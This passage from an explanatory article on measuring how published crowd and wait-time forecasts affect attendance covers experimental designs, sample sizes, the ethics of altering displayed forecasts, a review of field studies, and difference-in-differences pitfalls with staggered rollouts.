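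An operator with several sites can gain precision by switching the forecast on and off at different times across them, so that some sites show it and others don't under the same weather. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) combines balanced schedules of this kind with protection against carry-over. The sites need to be far enough apart that visitors diverted from one don't go to another instead.

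### Varying the share of users who see it

A saturation design measures interference instead of avoiding it. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) credits the design to Hudgens and Halloran (2008), who wanted a compromise between randomising individuals and randomising whole groups.

A hypothetical chain has museums in 12 towns, each with the same attendance as the museum in the example and the same number of app users, 200. The chain first assigns the towns at random to three equal groups. The forecast is shown to no users in the first group, half the users in each town in the second, and all users in the third. In the second group, the chain also chooses at random which users see it. On a Saturday when the baseline and the displayed forecast are both 1,000, the simple model predicts attendance of 1,000 in each town where no users see the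 forecast, 970 where half do, and 940 where all do.

In the half-exposed towns, comparing users who see the forecast with users who don't gives the effect on an individual. If users without the forecast come more often in these towns than in the towns with no display, the shorter queue has probably drawn them in. Comparing total attendance in the fully exposed towns with that in the unexposed towns gives the effect of a launch. The half-exposed towns also show whether the effect grows in proportion to the share of users exposed. If exposing the first half of users removes 30 visitors but exposing the second half removes only 15, scaling up an estimate from a small pilot will overstate the effect of a full launch.

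*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) explains how to test for spillovers when there are few groups. The test keeps the same untreated people, shuffles only the labels of their groups many times on a computer, and counts how often chance alone matches the observed result. It does not redraw the entire experiment, because that would give the treatment to some people who did not have it, and the hypothesis of no spillover does not determine how they would have behaved with it.

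In their small example, two groups have 60% of members treated and two have 20%. Those labels can be assigned in six ways, so the smallest possible p-value is one in six. Three groups at each level allow 20 arrangements, just enough for significance at 5%, and four allow 70. A chain with fewer than six sites could not get a significant result from this comparison, however many visitors it had. In simulations based on a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, with few areas at each level, Liu and colleagues found that conventional regression can wrongly reject limits on spillovers too often.

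The extra step is needed when groups are large. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that individual coin tosses are enough, because they expose some groups more than others by chance. That works for families or small classes, but among a museum's 200 app users, the exposed share would usually stay within four percentage points of one half, too narrow a range to show what happens at 0% or 100%.

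The design assumes that groups do not affect each other and that, within a group, only the number of treated people matters, not who they are. Towns an hour apart may satisfy the first assumption, but two museums in the same city probably don't. The second is doubtful for queues, because diverting 30 people who would have come at noon shortens the worst queue of the day, while diverting 30 at closing time hardly helps anyone. Random selection within each town makes large imbalances of this kind unlikely. A public sign is a bigger obstacle to the design, since the chain cannot hide it from half of the people who walk past.

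### Making small changes to the number

The last design leaves the display on for everybody and randomises the number. The museum computes its forecast as usual, then flips a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 100. On a Saturday when the baseline and the forecast are both 1,000, attendance averages 910 if the public sees 1,100 and 970 if it sees 900. Dividing the difference of 60 visitors by the 200 between the displayed numbers gives k = 0.3.

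As with any comparison of two displayed numbers, the museum doesn't need to know what visitors expected beforehand. The effects on quiet and busy days also don't cancel, as they do in an on/off comparison, because adding to the forecast lowers attendance by the same amount on both, at least while the response is linear. Because everyone sees the same number in each slot, the estimate includes reactions to the queue. Postponed visits still carry over, so the museum needs burn-in days here too.

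An operator can instead randomly choose a separate change for each user. In *Delay Information in Virtual Queues*, a ride-sharing platform divided 1,425,745 rides equally between a neutral wait estimate, a shorter one and a longer one. A platform can collect such a sample far faster than a museum can collect a sample of Saturdays, but users again interfere with one another because they compete for the same cars. Of the designs Li and colleagues tried in a simulated emergency department, small price changes for individual customers, analysed with the researchers' formula, gave the most accurate estimates. They recommend changes large enough to stand out from the noise but small enough that the response is nearly linear.

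The changes also have to show up after the display rounds the forecast. On a screen that rounds to the nearest 100, adding 25 to a forecast of 1,000 leaves the displayed number unchanged, while adding 25 to 1,030 raises it from 1,000 to 1,100.

### How many slots the museum needs

Suppose that attendance varies around the level the museum would expect from its unaltered forecast with a standard deviation, σ, of 80 arrivals per slot. The museum wants to test at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For two groups of equal size and independent slots, the standard formula for the number of slots in each group is

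n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference in average arrivals that the museum hopes to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With k at 0.3, changes of plus or minus 100 make δ equal to 0.3 × 200 = 60, so n is about 28.

| Change to the forecast | Difference in arrivals (δ) | Slots per arm |
|---|---|---|
| ±25 | 15 | 446 |
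| ±50 | 30 | 112 |
| ±100 | 60 | 28 |

Halving the change quadruples the number of slots needed. If each Saturday is one slot, the experiment takes 56 Saturdays with ±100, a little over a year, and 892 Saturdays with ±25, or 17 years. The museum could use hourly slots instead, but then people could move their visit from one slot to another by coming an hour or two earlier or later, so neighbouring slots would no longer be independent.

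Comparing attendance with the unaltered forecast, as well as between the two groups, saves a lot of time. Otherwise σ would include the ordinary variation between quiet and busy Saturdays. If σ rose to 200, as in the earlier example of baseline demand, even changes of ±100 would need about 174 slots per arm.

The required sample size also depends on k, the quantity being estimated, and a smaller k requires a larger experiment. If 3.1% of users were sensitive, as researchers estimated for patients in Hong Kong, and b were still 1.5, k would be about 0.05. Changes of ±100 would then need about 1,160 slots per arm. An operator who runs only 28 and finds no effect has not shown that people ignore the display. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides methods for planning the sample size when an experiment also varies the share of users treated.

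### Whether altered numbers mislead users

People consult a forecast because they believe it is the operator's best estimate. If the museum's model predicts 1,000 visitors and the museum displays 1,100, the change keeps away 30 people who would have come had they seen the real forecast. Displaying 900 brings in 30 people who would rather have avoided the crowd. None of them agreed to be shown an altered forecast. At a museum they lose an afternoon, but an emergency department patient might cross the city for a short wait that doesn't exist, or give up on care she needs because the displayed wait is too long.

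*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* names user welfare and the commercial value of a trusted service as reasons why operators may refuse to randomise predictions. Other researchers are already looking for biased numbers, and *Are Ride-Sharing Platforms Tempting Riders with Optimistic Time Estimates?* (2025) registers a trial that aims to detect whether ride-hailing apps understate pick-up times and to make riders aware if they do. If an operator's secret changes came to light, users might stop believing the display, which would also reduce the response the operator was trying to measure.

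One reply is to keep the changes within the forecast's own uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 80, attendance already differs from what the museum expects by more than 25 on about three days in four. Changing the forecast by ±25 raises its typical error only from 80 to about 84. Changes of ±100 raise it to about 128, which is hard to call harmless. But an experiment with ±25 changes takes 17 years of Saturdays, so this reply works best for operators with many sites or many slots.

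The operator can vary the displayed number more by switching between percentiles. A forecast is a range of possible crowds, and the operator chooses which point to display. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90th percentile of the museum's forecast is about 103 above the median. An experiment that switched between the two would need about 106 slots per arm, and both numbers would be true as long as the operator labelled them clearly on the screen. In *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) gave emergency patients the median, the 70th percentile or the 90th percentile of their predicted wait. They studied satisfaction among patients who had already arrived, so the trial doesn't measure k, but it shows that a hospital can run this kind of experiment.

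The labels matter, though, because Ansari and colleagues themselves describe the higher percentiles as overestimates. "Nine in ten patients wait less than three hours" is accurate, but "your wait: three hours" is misleading if the hospital expects two. A clear label may also change how people respond to the number, in which case the experiment measures the combined effect of the number and the wording. Operators will sometimes have to settle such questions themselves, since the ethics office that considered the emergency-department trial declared it "not human research".

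Another approach is to keep the estimate the same and vary its format. Zhang, in *Essays on Delay Information in Virtual Queues*, compared single wait times with ranges in field experiments on a ride-sharing platform. *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements* used data from two call centres of an Israeli bank, covering settings with no announcements and settings with announcements of differing accuracy. Such comparisons show whether a format or an announcement matters, but they don't measure k, because a range of 900 to 1,100 and a single figure of 1,000 have the same centre.

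Varying when forecasts are updated can give an estimate of k without publishing a false number. The museum could update its forecast at nine o'clock on some mornings and at eleven on others, chosen at random, and print the time of the last update beside it. Between nine and eleven, visitors would see the new forecast on some mornings and the old one on others. Where the two differ, the museum can relate later attendance to the size of the difference. It learns nothing on mornings when the forecast hasn't changed, and people who see the older number get worse information than the museum could have given them. For an emergency department, this is still easier to defend than adding an hour to the forecast wait, if the delay is no longer than patients would meet in ordinary use.

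## What people did when crowding was shown to them

Researchers have shown crowding levels to people choosing a doctor online, waiting for a tram in Krakow and boarding the metro in Stockholm. The share who said they would move, or did move, ranges from about 4% to 95%. The largest figures come from people who only said what they would do, so an operator who plans around those figures will expect too much from a display.

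### Choosing a doctor or a temple

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Adam, Werner and colleagues worried that apps meant to help people keep their distance might send them to the busiest places instead, because crowds can attract people as well as deter them. They ran an online experiment in Germany and Italy, described in LSE Business Review, in which participants chose between medical practices. Those shown each practice's crowding level were 4.6 times as likely to pick a less crowded one as those who weren't. The effect was stronger for live readings than for averages of past crowding. It was also stronger among participants with low health anxiety, which surprised the researchers.

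The ratio alone doesn't determine how many people changed their choice. If 4.6 is a ratio of probabilities, at most about 22% of participants could have picked a less crowded practice without the display, because 4.6 times any larger share would exceed 100%. If it is a ratio of odds, which statistical models of choice usually produce, the display could have raised the share from 50% to 82%, or from 20% to 53%.

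The experimenters controlled who saw the crowding levels, but participants only stated a choice and didn't have to travel further or give up a familiar doctor. The experiment also measured only choices between practices, so it can't show whether a display leads people to postpone a visit or stay at home. In 2020, people also had reason to avoid full waiting rooms because of the risk of infection, which may matter less at other times.

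*The Effect of Nudge Messages on Tourist Destination Choice* (Miyamoto and colleagues, 2025) is a Japanese trial designed to ask about 1,200 people which of two Kyoto temples they would visit in the autumn foliage season. Each temple has a crowding level, an admission fee, a travel time and a review score, so the answers can be used to estimate how much people would pay to avoid a crowd. All respondents see the crowding levels, and only the message beside them is randomized. One group reads "Do you want to see people, or the autumn leaves?", another reads that most tourists avoid crowds, and the rest get no message. The trial can therefore show whether a message makes people care more about crowding, but not how people respond when an operator starts displaying crowding levels. The registration, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

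### Waiting for the next tram

For *Should I stay or should I board?*, Drabicki, Cats and colleagues interviewed 377 passengers who were about to travel from eight bus and tram stops in Krakow in March and April 2019. Each passenger imagined a display showing how full the next two vehicles on their line were, and chose between boarding the first and waiting for the second.

| First vehicle | Second vehicle | Would wait 5 minutes | Would wait 10 minutes |
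|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately crowded | Seats available | 30% | 12% |
| Overcrowded | Moderately crowded | 75% | 45% |

When the first vehicle was overcrowded, the share of passengers willing to wait for the second was only one to three percentage points higher if it had free seats than if it had only standing room. Passengers cared much more about escaping a crush than about sitting down. A straight-line response, like the museum's, would not capture this difference. On a display with four crowding levels, the step from "moderately crowded" to "overcrowded" may change many people's decisions, and the step below it only a few.

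Other surveys had similar results. *Mitigating bus bunching with real-time crowding information* compares several of them and finds that willingness to wait rises sharply once crowding passes a threshold of discomfort. In the Paris metro, for example, it rose from 12% when the first train was slightly crowded to 75% when it was severely overcrowded.

Drabicki and colleagues also estimated the longest wait that passengers would accept. In the simplest version of their model, the appeal of skipping an overcrowded vehicle for a moderately crowded one is

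V = 5.29 − 0.705t

where t is the wait in minutes. The first number is the value of escaping the crush, and the second is the average cost of each minute at the stop. A passenger waits with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−V</sup>), which is one half when V is zero, at about 7.5 minutes. Some passengers mind waiting much less than others, and allowing for this raises the average acceptable wait to 8.9 minutes. It was 6.2 minutes for people who had to arrive on time and 12.1 minutes for everybody else.

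The passengers were making real journeys, but the display and the wait were hypothetical. Every passenger answered the same six questions, so the study had no comparison group without a display and no random assignment. The interview took about four minutes, nearly as long as the shorter wait, and most passengers could finish it before their vehicle came. About three quarters of the passengers were under 40. Older people were more willing to wait, so the researchers suspect that a more representative sample would have accepted longer waits.

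### Walking along the platform

A passenger who moves to an emptier carriage still leaves on the same train, so changing carriage should be less inconvenient than waiting. In an online questionnaire, Kim, Preston and Revell (2018), in *Exploring the effect of occupancy information on passengers’ behaviour change*, showed 119 people a mock-up of an app that displayed how full each carriage was. 95% said they were likely or highly likely to move along the platform to board a less busy carriage.

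That question didn't mention how far they would have to walk. The researchers then described a crowded platform at Gatwick Airport, where all but one of the London train's carriages were almost full. They asked about a commuter with a briefcase and a leisure traveller with two suitcases. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "highly likely".

| Distance to the empty carriage | Commuter | Leisure traveller |
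|---|---|---|
| 23 metres | 83% | 88% |
| 84 metres | 82% | 65% |
| 140 metres | 63% | 43% |

When the question included a long walk and heavy luggage, the share of respondents who said they would move fell from 95% to less than half of that, though the scenario was still hypothetical. All respondents saw the occupancy information, so the questionnaire doesn't measure how many would have moved without it. Kim and colleagues report that respondents who rated the information as the most important factor had 5 to 11 times the odds of intending to move. But those ratios compare people with different priorities, so they don't measure the effect of displaying the information.

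A trial in Stockholm in May 2015 tested a similar display on passengers waiting for real trains. On six weekday afternoons, a screen at Tekniska Högskolan metro station showed how full each of the next train's three cars was, in green, orange or red. Loudspeaker announcements gave the same information for part of each day. An observer at the previous station, a little over two minutes away, radioed the levels ahead. Before each report came in, the screen showed historical averages. Sensors in the trains' suspension weighed the cars, and the researchers used the weights to estimate how many people boarded each one.

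The comparison covered 57 trains from the trial and 72 from the same days a year earlier. Across all trains, the crowding display had no detectable effect. The first car, usually the fullest, took 54.7% of boarding passengers during the trial and 55.3% the year before. On trains that were already crowded when they arrived, the first car's share was 4.3 percentage points lower during the trial, and the second car's was 4.1 points higher. The third car, usually the emptiest, showed no detectable increase. On uncrowded trains, the first car's share rose by 2.8 points, which could easily have been chance.

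Here the passengers actually moved, even though it meant a longer walk. But nobody randomised the display, so the result depends on the two years being alike in every other respect. The crowded-train result is also fragile. The p-value was 0.03 for the second car but 0.06 for the first, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. When the researchers used a week from April 2015 for comparison, the changes went in the same direction but were not statistically significant, with data from only 28 trains. The effect was also not significant in a model in which it grew steadily with the train's load.

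The analysis also didn't use the colours that passengers saw. It counted a train as crowded if it arrived with more than 270 people, the median load. The screen showed a car in green if it held fewer than 150, so a train with 300 people spread evenly would have counted as crowded even though the screen showed all three cars in green. A switchback experiment that recorded each display would have given a much clearer answer.

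### Why people say more than they do

On the Stockholm platform, researchers filmed about 3,000 passengers as they passed under the screen, and only 31% visibly noticed it. In interviews, where everyone had just seen the display, 97% understood it and 85% found it useful. Multiplying the three figures, the researchers estimated that about 25% of passengers noticed, understood and valued the information. But only about 4% changed car, and only on crowded trains.

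The 95% in the British questionnaire and the 4% in Stockholm are therefore shares of different groups. Of every 100 people boarding in Stockholm, about 55 would have taken the first car without the screen. If 31% of those 55 noticed the screen, it could have moved 17 people to other cars, and it moved about four. That is roughly a quarter of the 17, compared with the 43% to 88% who said they would move at Gatwick.

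Low attention explains much of the difference between 95% and 4%, but probably not all of it. The calculation is rough. The margin of error on the Stockholm result runs from about zero to nine percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from none of the 17 people to half of them.

A longer walk at the destination probably explains much of the rest. Several stations further down the line, including the main interchange, have popular exits near the first car, so passengers who chose another car had to walk further when they got off. Respondents can ignore that walk when they tick "likely" on a questionnaire. In an earlier survey on the Seoul metro, 77% of passengers said they chose their car deliberately. Of those, 70% wanted a short walk at their destination and only 13% wanted a more comfortable trip.

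Even a hypothetical drawback makes people less willing to act on crowding information, as in the fall from 95% to 43% at Gatwick. In Krakow, the share willing to skip an overcrowded vehicle fell from 75% to 45% when the wait rose from five minutes to ten. A survey that describes such drawbacks in detail should therefore match real behaviour more closely than one that leaves them out.

Surveys also leave out how other people would react to the same information. In a questionnaire, a carriage described as empty stays empty however many respondents say they would walk to it. One of Kim and colleagues' respondents objected that the information might simply fill the emptier carriages. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which giving congestion information to all users was counterproductive in the short run.

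An operator can make the same mistake with its own survey. Suppose the museum asks its 1,000 prospective visitors what they would do if a display forecast 1,000 people, and 60% say they would stay away. A planner who takes this literally will expect 600 fewer visitors, ten times the true figure of 60. Only 200 of the 1,000 use the display, which makes the estimate five times too high. Only 30% of those users act on the forecast, half the share that said they would, which doubles the overestimate.

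### Tourists with tips on their phones

If low attention and the inconvenience of moving hold people back, real responses should be larger among people who have chosen to use a tool and have few fixed plans. Tourists roughly fit this description. Mitas, Badal and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me Where to Go*, recruited 269 people who had booked holidays in the Dutch province of Overijssel in the spring and summer of 2021. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Two groups received an app with a map, and two received personal suggestions over WhatsApp. Within each pair, one group's tips favoured attractions in busy areas and the other's favoured those in quieter areas. A tracking app then recorded where participants went.

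Compared with map users who had tips for busy areas, those who had tips for quiet areas had 0.12 times the odds of appearing near the promoted attractions in busy areas and 1.8 times the odds of appearing near the promoted attractions in quiet areas. These are large effects on where people actually went, but the first figure is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from about 0.03 to 0.52, so the reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about half to almost all.

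The WhatsApp results were less consistent. WhatsApp users with tips for quiet areas had twice the odds of appearing near the promoted quiet attractions compared with map users who had tips for busy areas. But WhatsApp users with tips for *busy* areas also had about 1.5 times the odds of those map users of appearing there, a result just short of statistical significance. Neither WhatsApp group differed detectably from those map users in how often they appeared near the busy attractions.

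The regional tourist board counted historic cities such as Zwolle and Deventer as less visited and wanted more people to go there. But WhatsApp users who received tips for quiet areas had only 0.15 times the odds of appearing in urban areas, although they spread over a larger part of those areas.

The experiment does not give an estimate of k, because the tips recommended places without showing how crowded they were. A tourist may have followed them only because the map highlighted an attraction in colour and left others grey. Every group also received tips, so the results only compare one kind of tip with another.

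The sample may also exaggerate the response. All participants had volunteered to receive tourist information, and Mitas and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them easier to influence. Only 155 of them supplied location data, so the groups may have been less comparable than when they were randomly assigned. The tracking app counted people who merely walked past an attraction. Museums and restaurants were closed during the spring part of the study.

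Spreading people out did not noticeably reduce their enjoyment of their holidays. The four groups gave their holidays average grades between 7.6 and 8.0 out of 10, and the differences were not statistically significant. Breda University of Applied Sciences' *Guiding the flow* (2025) also reports that visitors followed cues in tourist information and were just as happy in little-known places as in crowded ones.

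## Website launches and staggered rollouts

Many operators never run an experiment and instead launch their website for everybody on the same day. An analyst can still use the launch date, because nobody could react to the website before it existed. The simplest method is to compare attendance before and after the launch and attribute the whole change to the website.

Comparing days with the same forecast before and after a launch is valid only if attendance on those days would have stayed the same without the launch. Suppose the museum calculates forecasts for its own staff for a year, then launches its public display in January. On Saturdays with a forecast of 1,000, attendance was 1,000 before the launch and 990 afterwards, which suggests that the display kept 10 people away. But cheap rail fares also started in January and added 50 prospective visitors to each Saturday, which the forecasting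 model didn't yet account for. Without the display, 1,050 people would have come, so it actually kept 60 away.

On 19 February 2009, the two adult emergency departments in London, Ontario, a city of about half a million people, began publishing their average waits on a website, which they updated once a day. Xie and Youash (2011), in *The effects of publishing emergency department wait time on patient utilization patterns*, compared hospital records from before and after that date. The two departments, at University Hospital and Victoria Hospital, are about 15 minutes apart by car and share the same doctors, so most patients lose little by going to the one with the shorter wait.

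The earlier records run from August to January and the later ones from March to August, so any difference between winter and summer illnesses looks like an effect of the website. Even the change in the number of visits is unclear. Xie and Youash count 34,598 visits before the launch and 28,525 after it, but they give the end of the later period as August in the text and July in the tables. Average daily visits fell by 18% if August is included and by 1% if it is not.

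Waits did not clearly improve either. Xie and Youash write that the 95th percentile of the wait fell significantly at both hospitals, but in their table it rose, from 270 to 287 minutes at University Hospital and from 260 to 266 at Victoria, and neither change was statistically significant. Average waits rose by eight to ten minutes. Only the share of long waits fell, from about 13% to under 10% at each hospital, and the threshold for a long wait is four hours in the text but two in the table. If the threshold was four hours, about 8% of University Hospital's waits before the launch lasted between 240 and 270 minutes, which seems high for a department with an average wait of 107 minutes.

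### Comparing slopes instead of totals

A launch also allows a comparison that cheap rail fares would not bias. Before the launch, when only staff see the museum's forecasts, regressing arrivals on forecasts gives a slope of λ, the rise in baseline demand that accompanies each extra forecast visitor. After the launch, the slope is λ − k. The change, −k, is the causal effect on arrivals of raising the displayed forecast by one visitor. If k is 0.3, the slope falls from 1 to 0.7 with a perfect forecast, and might fall from 0.7 to 0.4 with a worse one. The change is −0.3 in both cases, so the analyst doesn't need to know λ.

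The analyst needs λ to stay the same. If the forecast becomes less accurate in summer and λ drops to 0.9, the slope after the launch will be 0.6 and the estimated effect will be −0.4 instead of −0.3.

Xie and Youash made this kind of comparison for patients who came by themselves, lived within 50 kilometres and did not have the most serious conditions. They tested whether a shorter wait at one hospital made patients more likely to choose it, and whether this tendency grew after the launch. They detected no such tendency before the launch, as one would expect, since the relative waits followed no pattern that patients could have guessed.

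They report that the tendency grew significantly after the launch, but their table of results contradicts this too. On days when University Hospital had the shorter wait, the launch multiplied the odds of choosing Victoria by 0.91, which is in the expected direction but not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03, p = 0.14). On days when Victoria had the shorter wait, the odds of choosing it should have risen, but the launch multiplied them by 0.99 (p = 0.84). Victoria's share of all visits was 62% both before and after. No known correction explains the contradiction, so the study is best read as finding no clear response.

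The study could easily have missed an effect. In June 2010 the website received 18 to 39 hits a day, from which Xie and Youash infer that 10% to 20% of patients used it. Usage may have been different at the launch, more than a year earlier, and some hits may have come from people who never went to hospital. If 10% of patients used the website, roughly 70% of the users who would otherwise have gone to Victoria would have had to switch hospitals for a study this precise to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If 20% used it, the figure would be about 35%.

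Hamilton's website, which opened ten years later and was updated more often, gave stronger results. Strobel, Ren and colleagues counted the new patients arriving at each site every 15 minutes, before and after the launch (*Do Patients Respond to Posted Emergency Department Wait Times*, 2021). They then related each site's wait to arrivals over the next hour, both there and at the other sites. This analysis produced the figure of about 10% fewer arrivals for every extra 60 minutes of waiting, or one fewer patient an hour at a department that receives ten. According to Hamilton Health Sciences, the researchers did not see this pattern in records from before the launch.

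The size of the estimated effect depends on the model. When Strobel and colleagues assumed a straight-line response, they found changes they call clinically modest. The 10% figure comes from models that allow a curved response, and the researchers conclude that patients may avoid a site only when its wait is very long. A rise from one hour to two may therefore deter far fewer than one patient in ten. The response was larger at community hospitals and urgent care centres, where patients tend to have milder complaints.

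The comparison with the earlier period removes any link between waits and later arrivals that existed all along, such as the one a slow average creates at night, but not a link that changed at about the same time as the launch. The website opened in December 2019, so any records from after March 2020 date from the pandemic, when people had new reasons to avoid a full waiting room whether or not they had seen the website. Strobel (2024) avoided such problems by comparing sites with similar predicted waits but different displayed waits.

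When the wait rose at one site in Hamilton, arrivals rose at the others, so part of the fall in arrivals at any one site was probably patients going to another site instead. Hamilton Health Sciences also credits the website with shorter waits, but the results in its article cover where patients went, not how long they waited.

### Adding a site without a display

An analyst who wants the total effect of a launch, and not just the response to a longer displayed wait, needs to know what would have happened to attendance without it. Difference-in-differences estimates this from a comparison site with no display:

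effect = (change at the site with the display) − (change at the comparison site)

Suppose a museum in another town gets the same cheap rail fares and its attendance rises from 800 to 850. Subtracting that rise of 50 from the first museum's change of −10 gives the correct estimate, −60.

The comparison assumes that the two museums would change by the same amount if neither had a display, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The museums can otherwise differ, including in size. Whether the assumption holds can depend on the unit of measurement. If the fares add 5% everywhere, the first museum gains 50 prospective visitors but the smaller one gains only 40, and subtracting the smaller museum's change in visitors from the first museum's gives −50. Comparing percentage changes works better here, because the first museum should have grown to 1,050 and fell 60 short of that. An analyst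 has to decide which version of the assumption is more plausible before seeing which gives the answer they prefer.

The estimate is also valid only if people don't react before the launch. If the museum announces in December that a crowd forecast is coming, some visitors may put off their trip until they can use it. December's attendance is then too low a baseline, and the forecast will appear to deter fewer people than it does.

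An event study applies the same subtraction to every month instead of to two long periods. The usual regression is

D<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + Σ<sub>e</sub> β<sub>e</sub> × 1[t − g<sub>i</sub> = e] + error

where D<sub>it</sub> is attendance at site i in month t. The α terms absorb permanent differences between sites, and the γ terms absorb changes that all sites share. Site i launches its display in month g<sub>i</sub>, and the bracket equals 1 when the site is e months past its launch and 0 otherwise. Each β<sub>e</sub> is therefore the gap between the site and its comparison at that distance from the launch, relative to the gap in the last month before it.

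If the two museums followed the same trend before the launch, the values of β for that period should be close to zero, for example +2, −1 and 0. The values after the launch show how the effect develops, perhaps from −20 in the first month to −60 after half a year as more people discover the display. A before-and-after average would merge these into one number that doesn't describe the effect at any particular time.

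Flat early values are reassuring, but they can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. Suppose the museum was already losing five visitors a month relative to the other town. The analyst would probably not notice the resulting drop of 15 over three months, because a monthly average of four Saturdays that each vary by about 80 still varies by about 40. A year after the launch, the drop would reach 60, the same size as the effect the analyst is looking for, even if nobody had looked at the display.

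Operators also choose when to launch. A hospital may put its waits online because it has just had a terrible winter. Its arrivals would probably have fallen back towards normal by spring anyway, while a hospital that had an ordinary winter would show no such fall. A difference-in-differences analysis comparing the two would count that fall as an effect of the website. An event study can reveal the problem, because the months before the launch stand out as unusually busy, but it doesn't show how far arrivals would have fallen without the website.

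### When the missing visitors go to the comparison site

The other museum was in a different town. When the display puts people off, they go to a nearby site instead, though such a site is often a more tempting comparison because it shares the same weather, school holidays and tourists. Suppose the analyst uses the gallery across the river, which has no display, and nothing else changes between the two periods.

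| Site | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum with a display | 1,000 | 940 | −60 |
| Gallery across the river | 500 | 540 | +40 |
| Both together | 1,500 | 1,480 | −20 |

Difference-in-differences gives −60 − 40 = −100. This estimate is wrong for both the museum and the city because it double-counts the 40 people who crossed the river, once as a loss at the museum and again as a gain at the gallery. A city council that wanted to reduce total visitors would think the display five times as effective as it is.

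The event study doesn't reveal this mistake. No visitors switched sites because of the forecasts before the launch, so attendance at the two sites follows parallel trends until then, and the gap opens exactly when a real effect should appear. The better the gallery is as a substitute for the museum, the more closely their attendance will have moved together before the launch, and the larger the error will be.

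Averaging over many nearby sites makes the estimate for the museum more accurate but does not solve the problem for the city. If the 40 people spread evenly over ten galleries, each gallery gains four visitors and the estimate becomes −64, close to the museum's own loss of 60. But an analyst may mistake such small gains for noise and conclude that all 60 people stayed at home.

A distant comparison site works better if it passes the parallel-trends test. The first museum loses 60 visitors and the gallery gains 40 relative to the museum in the other town, so the net effect on the city is a loss of 20 visitors. Calculating this effect requires counting attendance everywhere the missing visitors might have gone. This is easier for hospitals than for museums, because people who need treatment rarely choose a non-medical alternative. The count for hospitals should still include walk-in clinics,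 which Xie and Youash mention as a possible destination that their data did not cover.

In many hospital networks, every nearby site has a wait-time display. London's two departments launched theirs at the same time, as did the sites on Hamilton's website. Without a comparison site, researchers may have to model how patients choose between sites, as Park and colleagues did with more than 1.3 million visits to 17 departments in Hong Kong.

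Evidence from the United States also suggests that wait-time displays link neighbouring hospitals. Jing Dong, Elad Yom-Tov and Galit Yom-Tov examined more than 200 hospitals that publish their waits (Kurczy 2019, *Improving Hospital Operations, Bed by Bed*). In *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, they conclude that patients seem to consider the published waits when choosing a hospital. How far this balances the load across hospitals depends on how sensitive patients are to waiting, how busy the network is, how much the hospitals differ and how they calculate the wait.

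Publishing a rolling average of wait times may do harm. Such averages caused swings in simulations by Dong and her co-authors, who also found signs of these swings in real American networks. Dong told Kurczy that hospitals' current practice was to publish a four-hour moving average, and she recommended more up-to-date figures. Grand Strand Health's *ER wait times* page, for example, describes a four-hour rolling average that the hospital updates every 30 minutes.

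In a seminar abstract of the same study, they wrote that they "show" that patients take the information into account, but the published abstract more cautiously offers evidence that "suggests" it. The swings would be a serious problem for anyone who used one hospital in such a network as a control for its neighbour, because if ten patients move from one to the other, the difference in patient numbers changes by 20.

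### When the display catches on slowly

An operator with several sites often launches displays at one site after another. This staggered rollout can suit difference-in-differences, because sites still waiting for the display can serve as comparisons for those that have it. A rail strike or heatwave may coincide with a single launch, but is unlikely to coincide with every launch when there are many on different dates. However, the analysis may also use sites that have already launched as comparisons, which works only if the display's effect on them has stopped changing.

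Suppose two museums in distant towns each have a baseline of 1,000 visitors on busy Saturdays. The early museum launches its display in spring and the late museum in autumn. When a display is new, one prospective visitor in 15 uses it. If b is 1.5 and the forecast is 200 above what people expected, the display reduces attendance by 20. Half a year later, one in five uses it, and the same forecast reduces attendance by 60.

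| Site | Winter | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early museum | 1,000 | 980 | 940 |
| Late museum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |

In spring, the early museum's attendance falls by 20 and the late museum's stays the same, so the estimate of −20 is correct. In autumn, the late museum's attendance falls by 20. Attendance at the early museum, now the comparison, falls by 40 over the same months because more people have started to use its display. The estimate for the late museum is therefore −20 − (−40) = +20, which makes the display appear to attract visitors even though it reduced attendance at both museums.

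A standard regression includes the second comparison automatically, though few analysts would choose it deliberately. If the analyst gives each museum and each season its own constant and estimates one common effect of having a display, the regression averages the −20 and the +20 and returns exactly zero. The true effects are −20, −60 and −20, which average about −33. More data from the same two museums would make the estimate look more precise, but it would still be zero.

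Ordinary event studies can go wrong in the same way when launch dates differ. The regression may mix one site's effect six months after launch into the estimate for another site's first month. It can also mix post-launch effects into the estimates for the months before launch, which makes the check for parallel trends unreliable.

Economists have developed estimators that leave out the bad comparisons, and two of the best known appeared in 2021. Callaway and Sant'Anna group sites by launch date and calculate a separate effect for each group in each period. They measure the change since just before that group's launch and subtract the change at sites that have not launched yet or never will. They then average the results, for instance over all sites six months past their launch. Sun and Abraham apply the same idea in a regression, with a separate set of event-study terms for each group. They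 compare each group with the sites that never launch or, if there are none, with the last group to launch, using only the periods before that last group's launch.

In the example, two museums aren't enough for either method after spring, because by autumn both have displays and neither can show what would have happened to the other without one. With a third museum that never launches a display and stays at 1,000, both methods recover all three effects, −20 and −60 for the early museum and −20 for the late one. The averages by time since launch are −20 for a new display and −60 for one that is half a year old, so the operator can also see that the response to the display is still growing.

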